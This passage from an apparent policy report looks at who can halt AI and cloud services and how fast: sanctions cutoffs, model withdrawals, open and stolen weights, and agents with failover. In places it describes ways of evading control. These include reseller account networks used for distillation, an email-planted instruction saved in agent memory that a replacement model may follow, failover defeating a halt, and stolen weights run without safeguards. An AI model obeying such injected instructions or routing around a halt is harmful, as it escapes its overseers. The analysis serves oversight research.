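On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed the order imposing sanctions on Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His bank accounts were also frozen (Quell, 2026, *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*). The exact date of the email cutoff is not public, so it may have come within days of the order or more than three months after it.

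Who disconnected Khan is disputed. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never suspended its services to the court itself. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, when he told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's (*Oral evidence*, 2026). When a member put it to him that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction and had cut Khan off, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off. It isn't clear how much he meant to concede.

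Dutch newspapers gave a less flattering account early in 2026, according to Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026). They reported that Microsoft had explicitly told the court what to do, and that the whole organisation's email might otherwise have been at risk. Both versions can be true if the court's own administrators closed the account after Microsoft explained the alternative. In that case, a supplier can cause a cutoff and still deny having carried it out.

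Microsoft has apparently tried to avoid this position. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* cites a report in the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche that the company's lawyers now regard it as a mere provider of a technical platform, so customers must decide which employees get accounts. That might protect the next sanctioned official, but it would not help if the United States sanctioned the customer as a whole.

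By December 2025, US sanctions covered eleven officials of the International Criminal Court. The court's investigations slowed in the first months of the sanctions, partly because staff did not know what might count as an illegal service, but they did not stop. The court backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving it. On 31 October 2025, it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a company the German government owns.

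Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported almost eleven months later that the court no longer used Microsoft's software. The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance.

The court's evidence systems were probably harder to replace than its office software. In 2022, the court signed a five-year contract for RelativityOne, an American cloud service that its prosecutors use to store and analyse evidence. A second evidence system, eVault, comes from a company in Boston. Moving a prosecutor's mailbox to Switzerland takes an afternoon, but if the court moves a war-crimes archive, it must be able to show later that nobody altered the evidence in transit.

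By 9 October 2026, the United States had announced sweeping sanctions on the court itself. *US sanctions* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says they threaten to cripple the court's operations. Any American supplier the court still depends on now has a much stronger reason to stop serving it than Microsoft had in 2025.

### Nayara Energy and the fear of breaking sanctions

On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that the Russian oil company Rosneft partly owns. Nayara accounts for about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara, although neither company is European.

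Nayara lost email and Microsoft Teams, which staff used for meetings and messages. It also complained of losing its own data and tools it had paid for in full, in a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The company reportedly turned to an Indian email provider in the meantime.

The cutoff lasted at least two days. Rediff (2025) reports that Microsoft stopped the services on Monday 28 July and restored them at 10 am on Wednesday. But the cutoff probably began earlier, because the Delhi High Court issued notice on Nayara's petition that same Monday, and the lawyers would have had only hours to write it if the services had stopped that day. The cutoff lasted at most twelve days, counting from the European listing.

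Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Microsoft had some reason to worry, because its large European subsidiaries must obey EU law. But it restored the services while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests that the sanctions did not clearly require a cutoff. Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Because Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, the court closed the case without ruling on whether it had been entitled to withdraw them. The court left Nayara free to bring the matter back if the problem recurred.

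Nayara also cut production at its refinery around this time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions hurt the refinery by disrupting storage and shipping, so the production cut is not evidence of damage from the loss of Microsoft's services.

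### An Israeli unit and Microsoft's own rules

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's cloud storage and AI services without a government order. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Microsoft's terms of service forbid. The company announced a review on 15 August, and its president told staff about the cutoff on 25 September.

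Microsoft reviewed its own accounts, documents and messages without reading the customer's files, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). It found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers. A host that keeps such commitments may learn only from a journalist or whistleblower how its AI services are being misused.

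Microsoft disabled the services 41 days after announcing the review, which was still under way. By then, the unit appears to have already moved its data out of the Netherlands, within days of the Guardian's article, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions. Microsoft's decision covered only certain subscriptions, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

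Microsoft's cutoff enforced its rules on its own machines but may have done little to stop the surveillance. Another supplier with weaker rules, or one that knew less about how its services were used, could take over the same work.

### American models and Chinese customers

The best-known cutoffs of AI models are also company policies. OpenAI has never offered its models in China, but Chinese developers used its API anyway. In late June 2024, the company warned them that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July, which gave them about two weeks to move. Chinese rivals, including Alibaba and Baidu, offered them free usage and help in switching.

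After OpenAI cut off direct access, some Chinese customers could still use its models without switching to a rival. Microsoft had its own right to sell the models and kept offering them to eligible Chinese companies from data centres outside China.

A block based on location also misses Chinese companies that operate elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Until then, a Chinese group could have used Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would reduce its revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

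Ownership rules depend on customers giving their real names. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a month or two.

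Anthropic said the laboratories had bought access from commercial resellers, which run large networks of accounts and mix different customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

To stop a reseller, a provider has to detect accounts faster than the reseller can open them. Suppose, for illustration, that each new account costs the reseller $5. If the provider bans each account after 500 requests, the bans add one cent to the price of a request, which the reseller's customers would hardly notice. If it bans each account after only ten requests, they add 50 cents, and many customers would look elsewhere. Stricter identity checks can therefore be useful even when they don't stop every false account, because they make each replacement more expensive. However, honest customers also have to prove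 who they are.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese laboratory that loses access to Claude still has its own models, but it needs chips to train and run them. American export controls have long restricted sales of the best chips to China. Chinese companies could legally get around these controls by renting Nvidia chips in another country's data centres, because the chips never entered China.

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, might now need a licence for its chips because of who its tenants are. Its operator therefore has to identify the tenants' owners, which subsidiaries and intermediaries make difficult, as they do for Anthropic.

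The rule is too new to have shown much effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. The obvious replacement is Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode. Losing rented chips would do more to slow the next model than to stop the existing ones, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

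### How much warning a customer gets

The customers in these cases had very different amounts of time to prepare.

| Customer | Time from first public sign to cutoff | What it turned to |
|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor | Less than four months | Swiss email |
| Nayara Energy | At most 10 days | Reportedly an Indian email provider, then Microsoft again |
| Israeli military unit | 50 days | Reportedly Amazon's cloud |
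| Chinese users of OpenAI's API | About two weeks | Chinese models, or OpenAI's through Microsoft |

Advance warning is most useful to a customer that needs to save its data. The Israeli unit could copy its recordings and leave. A company that relies on a hosted model can save its prompts and documents, but it cannot take the model because it never had the weights. It has to find a substitute and test whether its software works with it. Two weeks may be enough time to do this for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but probably not for a system that helps doctors read scans.

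### When the customer is the Pentagon

The United States government has had a similar fear about an American company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

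The government argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude or quietly change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. Anthropic denied that it could. It told a court that it had no remote switch for the copies the military used, and that any update needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider. This is consistent with how Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, where Anthropic has no access to the copies.

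Even if the denial is true, a developer can influence a customer more slowly, by declining to supply the next version or by training it to refuse certain tasks. An army that had built its planning around Claude would then have to keep using an ageing model or find another supplier.

The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. HSF Kramer reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood.

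Three months before that ruling, the Commerce Department had relied on the same ability that worried the Pentagon. Its June letter could work only because Anthropic could withdraw a model from its users. A state can protect itself from a cutoff by running an isolated copy that the vendor cannot access, but then the vendor cannot stop that copy if it turns out to be dangerous. Someone in the ministry needs the means to shut it down and the expertise to judge when to do so.

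### Europe's sovereign clouds

Few European governments have the Pentagon's bargaining power with American vendors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 69 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure market, and European providers hold about 13 per cent, according to a European Parliament report cited by Krytyka Polityczna. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the aim was to ensure that nobody held a "kill switch" over essential European services. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nine days later made that concern more concrete.

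The proposal would make public bodies choose cloud and AI services according to how sensitive the work is. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 requires only that the data stay in the EU, which the large American companies can already ensure. Level 2 also requires a provider to show that it is independent of non-EU governments and to disclose where its software comes from. Level 3 requires European ownership and control, which excludes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as they are now. The proposal is not yet in force because the member states and the European Parliament still have to approve it.

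The European Commission already buys sovereign cloud services, which are meant to stay under local legal and operational control, but it has not required purely European technology. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin, 2026), a commentary from the public-relations firm Edelman, describes four contracts that the Commission awarded in April, worth up to €180 million in total. One went to a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus. That group uses S3NS, a French company that runs Google's cloud software and is controlled by the defence group Thales. The other three groups used European technology and received a higher sovereignty rating.

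The difference in rating is reasonable. If Washington ordered Google to stop supplying S3NS, the French operator might keep its machines running, but it could lose updates and technical help. Without them, the service would become less secure month by month, as attackers found faults that nobody in France could repair. Its customers would still be much better off than Nayara, because they would have months to plan their departure.

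### What local hosting does not change

American companies have responded by building more data centres in Europe and promising to keep Europeans' data there. Critics usually object that a server's location does not decide whose law its owner must obey. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data they control when US authorities make a valid demand, wherever the data are stored. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French senator that he could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement.

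The CLOUD Act covers disclosure of data and gives nobody the power to turn a service off. A shutdown would more likely come from sanctions or export controls. The two risks are often conflated in European debate, but they need different remedies.

A customer can limit disclosure by encrypting stored files with a key that only the customer holds, as Milward recommended to the British committee. Encryption does not keep the service running, and it is of limited use with an AI model, which ordinarily has to process a question in readable form to answer it.

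Local servers do not prevent a shutdown if an American company can still control them from elsewhere. In June, AWS withdrew Fable 5 in every region, so customers who used European data centres lost the model too.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge any order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary, and it has since written that promise into contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. If the challenge failed, European partners would take over the operations, using backup copies of Microsoft's code kept in Switzerland. Milward also pointed to Azure Local, which can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to Microsoft.

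The promise to sue offers less protection against a sudden order than it appears to, because a company generally has to obey an export order while challenging it. The June controls ended before any court had ruled. The backup in Switzerland, by contrast, gives someone else the means to keep the service running. The equivalent for an AI model would be a copy of the weights held by a European operator. The operator would have to receive the copy before any order like the June letter, because such an order would block the transfer. Developers are also unlikely to hand over their most valuable asset, and each additional holder would be another place where the weights could be stolen or a later halt could fail.

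### Would American assurances be enough?

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans have misread the June withdrawal. He calls it a knee-jerk response to a reported jailbreak, for which export controls were the only tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without making its most profitable companies turn customers away. He proposes that the United States guarantee Europeans access to its AI technology, which would also serve the American aim of keeping allies from buying Chinese technology.

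The economic part of this argument is strong. Milward made the same point to the British committee, saying that technology is among America's greatest exports and that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off customers. The committee's chair replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. The ICC case also counts against the argument, because the US government was willing to disrupt an institution that most of its allies belong to, even though this did some harm to American companies.

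So far, the US government has not offered the guarantee. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026 with informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips. It received no assurances about future access to American chips or models, although Reiners says this was the main request of Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official.

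Even a written guarantee would probably contain an exception for national security, which was the basis for the June order. The guarantee would protect Europeans better if it also promised notice, because a government with 30 days' warning before losing a model could test a replacement. It would still need an emergency exception for models too dangerous to leave running that long, and the two sides would have to agree on who decides what counts as an emergency.

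European customers can also reduce their dependence on American suppliers without waiting for the US government to act. A European company can run Chinese open-weight models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, on its own servers, where no foreign supplier can withdraw them. These models also cost much less to run than their American rivals.

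## Models running on someone else's hardware

Mistral, the French company that trained Mistral Large 4, published the model's weights in October 2026. When a factory runs the model on its own server, the factory's requests never reach Mistral. Mistral can stop releasing new versions, refuse technical support and perhaps withdraw the licence, but none of these would stop the model running there.

Developers also can't force a repair onto copies that other people run. Users of Fable 5 could not opt out of the classifier that Anthropic added in June. Mistral could publish a similar classifier, but each user would have to install it, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model would not install it. California's SB 1047 would have exempted copies outside a developer's control from its shutdown requirement.

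### How weights leave the developer

A developer that releases a model's weights deliberately gives up control of it. Mistral advertises that its users can "own, customize, and control" their AI. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. That testing period was probably the last time Mistral could have halted the model alone. Other groups now distribute converted versions, so the model would stay online even if Mistral deleted its download page.

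A developer can also install a closed model on a customer's own servers. Banks and ministries buy models this way to keep their data on their own premises. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini for servers with no connection to the internet. The customer's administrators can stop such a copy in minutes. The developer can do so only if the installation stays connected and the contract allows it, which is unlikely on a classified network.

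The US government does not want any company to be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that soldiers depend on, according to an official memo that Krikorian quotes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in such a system has to warn the customer and wait for them to switch it off. Suppose a model runs at 40 ministries. Staff at 37 of them switch it off after a day, but the other three take two weeks because they are in the middle of military exercises. The time to halt is two weeks, because the model is still running until the last ministry switches it off, even though the average delay is just under two days.

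Weights can also be leaked or stolen. A thief has reason to hide the theft, and the developer may not notice it. The stolen model may also be more dangerous than the one paying customers get, because some safeguards are separate programs. For example, someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 could run the model without its classifiers. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of technology for securing weights as "medium", meaning that it needs significant further work before real-world use.

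### Who can stop a copy

The times in this table are rough estimates. They start when someone asks the actor to stop the model.

| Who acts | Open-weight model | Closed model on a customer's premises | Leaked or stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs the copy | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes, but probably unwilling |
| Company renting out the server | Hours, if it knows which customer to cut off | Usually not involved | Hours, if it knows which customer to cut off |
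| Site distributing the file | Hours to days, for new downloads only | No public file to remove | Days to weeks, for new downloads only |
| Court enforcing a licence or copyright | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months or years | The same, and the contract names the customer | The same, once someone has identified the holder |
| Government seizing the server | Days, if it has an address within its borders | Days, if it has an address within its borders | Days, once it has found the server |

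Courts and police can do little about a copy of a model if they don't know who is running it. If the server is abroad, the police also need help from another government, which may take months or never come. Seizing a server removes only the copies on it, and the operator may have another on a hard drive at home.

### What takedown notices did about LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta began offering the models on 24 February to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan.

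The link used BitTorrent, which passes a file directly between users' computers, so no single company held the copy that everyone was downloading. CyberScoop soon found various such links to the model. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice (Meta, 2023) on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. The company named one repository (a project folder), llama-dl, and alleged that most copies of it also infringed Meta's rights. By the next day, GitHub had applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

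American copyright law gives websites a strong reason to comply with takedown notices. GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* explains that a site that follows the rules on notices is not liable for its users' infringements. Otherwise, a single claim could cost the site up to $150,000. Hugging Face was more deliberate about at least one of Meta's requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member osanseviero announced that the company was investigating and asked both sides to comment in public.

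The notices could not affect BitTorrent or the copies people had already saved, but they probably made LLaMA harder for casual users to find and may have discouraged companies from building products on it. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In July, Meta released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, and the leaked model soon mattered much less.

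Even a removal from GitHub may not last. The user can file a counter notice, and GitHub warns that the complainant must then go to court to keep the material offline. The court might have to decide whether copyright protects weights, since their values come from a training process rather than a human author.

### Whom a licence can stop

A licence is most useful against companies that sell access to a model. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) reports that anyone selling the model as a commercial service needs a separate licence from Mistral. A hosting company in Paris that ignored this would have a public address, customers and money to lose, so a letter from Mistral's lawyers might make it stop. Most people don't own the hardware to run the model, so stopping the commercial hosts would cut off many users, but private copies would keep running.

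The licence gives Mistral much less power over someone who got the file from a friend. That person may never have agreed to its terms, in which case Mistral would have to rely on copyright, with the uncertainty just described. Some developers have given up most of this power. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, which has no provision for withdrawal, so a clinic that uses R1 can be fairly confident of keeping it.

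### Eight chips are enough

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit or 8-bit number. Rounding the numbers to 4 bits makes the file smaller, usually with little loss of quality. The memory needed for a model with a trillion parameters is then:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 billion bytes = 500 GB

A standard AI server contains eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run models. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 640 GB. The weights fit, leaving 140 GB for the text the model is working on.

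Mistral Large 4 is a good check on this sum. Its 1.05 trillion parameters would take up 525 GB at exactly 4 bits each. The actual file is 610 GB, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), because Mistral keeps some layers at 8 bits. That would almost fill the memory of a server of H100s, so people use newer chips with more memory. The model uses only about 49 billion parameters for each piece of text, but the server has to load all 1.05 trillion because the next piece may need different ones.

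More aggressive rounding makes the model small enough for a desktop computer. The smaller versions in this table come from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,060 GB | One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips (2,100 GB) |
| 4-bit | 610 GB | One server with eight Nvidia B200 chips (1,440 GB) |
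| 2-bit | 378 GB | A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | A Mac Studio desktop with 256 GB of memory |

The 1-bit version is noticeably worse than the full model. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the two choose the same next token (a word or part of a word) about 91 per cent of the time. A different token is often just as good, but in a long task the model has many chances to go wrong, so someone who needs reliable answers would want the full model on the server.

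Larger models can still fit on a single server. Tunguz puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. A server with eight B200s would have only 40 GB to spare, but one with eight B300s would have plenty.

Renting a suitable server for Mistral Large 4 costs tens of thousands of dollars a month. Digital Matters calculates that the server would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to be cheaper than Mistral's own API, which charges $2.10 per million output tokens. Few organisations need that much text, so most that host the model themselves probably care more about privacy or independence than saving money.

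The price would not deter a well-funded criminal group, and hardly anyone would notice the group running the model. To the host, it would look like an ordinary customer keeping eight chips busy. If the group bought a server instead, the server would draw roughly as much power as two home car chargers, an amount a small office might use. The seller would have a record of the sale among many others to hospitals, banks and universities. An individual running the 1-bit version on a desktop computer would leave even less evidence. Barnett and colleagues rate the monitoring of consumer hardware as "low" readiness, their lowest grade, meaning it lacks even working prototypes.

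Serving a model to the public is much harder to hide. A service with a million users needs many servers, a way to take payments and a website people can find, and each involves a company that could refuse to do business with it.

### How far behind open models are

Open models are months behind closed ones, so the lack of an off-switch matters more than it would if they were years behind. In May, before the release of Fable 5, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The previous October, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

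The gap is wider for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in its own tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its earlier tests had shown a gap of six to ten months.

Some of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to do well on tests they have seen.

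The gap also limits how long withdrawing a hosted model can keep its abilities out of reach. If the US government had kept Fable 5 offline for good, an open model of similar ability would probably have appeared within a year. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went further in June, arguing that the government could not contain the capability because Chinese laboratories had released comparable open models, including GLM-5.2, around the same time.

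He conceded that this did not prove they were as good as Anthropic's best, and later tests suggest that they were not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore did deprive attackers of some hacking ability, though perhaps only for some months.

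### One fact, two readings

Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user. Companies that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday night in June have good reason to want one. Mistral makes the same case to security teams, arguing that a closed model may refuse legitimate defensive work or its provider may change the rules. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

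For the same reason, nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If a hosted model did this, its developer could add a filter the same day. Z.ai can improve GLM-5.4, but attackers can keep using GLM-5.3.

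Built-in refusals offer some protection. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses about 97 per cent of malicious requests in its cybersecurity tests. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. Barnett and colleagues also rate the readiness of models that resist such retraining as "low".

The case for releasing a model's weights is strong when the model can do little that older open models cannot. Being able to recall it would hardly help, and its users gain a tool that no supplier can withdraw. The case is weaker when the model would give many people a dangerous ability for the first time. Waiting six months keeps the developer's options open, because it cannot take the weights back once it publishes them. In the meantime, though, defenders have to rely on hosted models.

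Any decision to stop an open model therefore has to come before its release. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting releases, so mainly authority and agreement are missing. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August.

### Weights that expire or need particular chips

A developer could in principle ship a model that stops working unless somebody renews it. Ordinary software often does this with an expiry date in a licence file. Such a check is useless for an open-weight model, because the user can load the weights into a different program that does not check the date.

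Expiring keys could work better for a closed model on a customer's premises. The developer would encrypt the weights and supply a key that worked for, say, 30 days. The key would work inside a protected part of the chip that the customer could not read. To stop the model, the developer would withhold the next key. Staff could carry the keys in by hand, so the method would work even on a network with no outside connection.

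How quickly the developer could stop a model depends on the keys' renewal period. With 30-day keys, a model would keep running for an average of 15 days after the developer decided to stop it, and for 30 days at worst. Daily keys would cut the average to half a day, but an outage at the developer lasting more than a day would shut down every customer's model. An army would object to either version, since both would give the developer the power that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.

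Hardware-bound weights run properly only on chips the developer has approved. The developer can, for example, encrypt the weights with a key that depends on a secret built into each chip. A thief who copied the file from a customer's disk could not then use it on another machine. Encryption would not help if the thief took the weights from the developer's own training computers, where engineers need an unencrypted copy.

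Expiry dates are routine in ordinary software, and some current AI chips can already keep data encrypted while they process it. But such locks are hard to secure against an owner with physical access to the machine and plenty of time. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of both hardware-bound models and usage limits built into chips as "low". Engineers cannot add even a perfect lock to weights that people have already downloaded.

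## Agents that keep running after the model is cut off

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, people chatting with it had to pick another model. An agent's software can switch models automatically. The agent also keeps its passwords, notes and any orders it has placed with other companies. Withdrawing the model may therefore interrupt an agent for only a few seconds, or leave it idle but ready to start again.

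### The parts of an agent

| Part | What it does | When the model stops answering |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | No new steps until some model answers |
| Controlling software | Sends instructions to the model and carries out the steps it chooses | Keeps running, and retries, switches models or reports an error |
| Memory | Stores notes, plans and past messages | Stays on disk, where another model can read it |
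| Credentials | Give access to mailboxes, payment accounts and other services | Stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Scheduled jobs | Start work at set times | Still start on time, but fail if they need the missing model |
| Rented server | Runs the software | Stays on as long as someone pays for it |
| Other agents it has started | Do parts of the work, sometimes on other companies' systems | Continue if their own models still answer |

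Some scheduled jobs run without a model. If a user asks an agent to forward invoices every morning, the agent may write a short script to do it. The script is ordinary code, so it would keep forwarding invoices even if every AI model were shut down.

An agent's saved memory can carry a fault from one model to the next. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to copy all contracts to an outside address, and the agent might save it in its notes. If the developer then withdraws the model, the replacement model reads the same notes and may follow the instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that repairs after an incident cover summaries, permissions and cached plans as well as the original memory.

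### Switching to another model

OpenClaw is agent software that people can run on their own computers. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, when a model fails, the software first tries any other account its owner has with the same provider, then the next model on a list the owner has set up. A revoked key, an unpaid bill, an overloaded service or a model-not-found error can trigger the switch.

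Willison's script got an error of that last kind when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Under OpenClaw's current rules, an agent that received the same error would have switched to its backup model and kept running. The switch lasts one turn. OpenClaw then tries the original model again, so the agent returns to it soon after the developer restores it.

Scheduled jobs can use the same list of backups. An owner who prefers that the agent stop can leave the list empty. OpenClaw also reports an error instead of switching if the user has chosen a particular model for the conversation.

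Whether switching to a backup model defeats the purpose of a halt depends on the reason for the halt. If the withdrawn model gave bad medical advice because of a fault in its weights, switching to a sound model solves the problem and keeps the service open. But if a criminal has told an agent to break into a company's servers, the backup model receives the same instructions and stolen passwords. It may refuse or be less capable, but the first model's developer has no control over that.

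*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nine let users choose among models from different providers, which makes it easier to change supplier after a cutoff. But nearly all 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acting together, could therefore have interrupted most of these agents, at least until the owners found other models. An agent with its own copy of a model's weights would not depend on these companies.

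### A night with a travel-booking agent

Suppose a small firm has an agent that books staff travel. Its software runs on a rented cloud server, where a scheduled job starts it at 2 am every night. The agent reads requests from a mailbox and buys tickets on a travel site, one every two minutes. It logs in with an access token, a temporary pass issued by the company that manages the firm's logins (the identity provider). Each token lasts an hour, and the software can renew it without anyone's approval. The agent uses model A, with model B, from another developer, as a backup.

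One night, the developer of model A withdraws it at 2:20 am.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 am | The job starts the agent, which gets a one-hour token |
| 2:20 am | Model A stops answering, and the software switches to model B within seconds |
| 3:00 am | The token expires, and the software renews it |
| 3:30 am | The agent finishes the night's bookings |
| 2:00 am the next night | The job starts the agent again, which tries model A and then uses model B |

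The withdrawal delays the bookings by a few seconds. Without model B, the run would have ended at 2:20 am with ten tickets bought, but the job would still have started every night and failed. If model A came back after 18 days, as Fable 5 did, the agent would start buying again that night. It might work through 18 days of old requests before anyone remembered it was there.

Now suppose model A works normally but the agent is buying the wrong tickets, and someone at the firm notices at 2:20 am. She asks the identity provider to cut the agent off. The provider can refuse to renew the agent's token, but many sites accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the provider has revoked it. The agent could therefore buy 20 more tickets over the next 40 minutes. If tokens lasted only five minutes, it could buy two or three, but an outage at the provider would then lock everyone out,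 as with expiring keys for weights.

The times below are rough estimates for this example, starting from each actor's decision to act.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Time needed | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm using the agent | The current run, the nightly job and the server | Seconds to minutes | Orders that the travel site has already accepted |
| Developer of model A | Answers from model A | Minutes to hours | The agent, using model B |
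| Maker of the agent software | Every agent it hosts itself, but not copies on customers' servers | Minutes for hosted agents | Copies on customers' servers, unless their owners install an update |
| Identity provider | New tokens, and the current one if the site checks for revocation | Seconds for new tokens, up to an hour for the current one | Anything that uses a separate password |
| Travel site | The firm's account and any unfilled orders | Minutes | The agent's work on other sites |

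The firm can stop more than anyone else can, but its staff are probably asleep at 2:20 am. They also have to stop both the current run and the nightly job, because the job would start another run the next night and deleting it doesn't end the current one. Shutting down the server stops both, but a second agent on another server could keep using a copy of the token.

### The email deletion of February 2026

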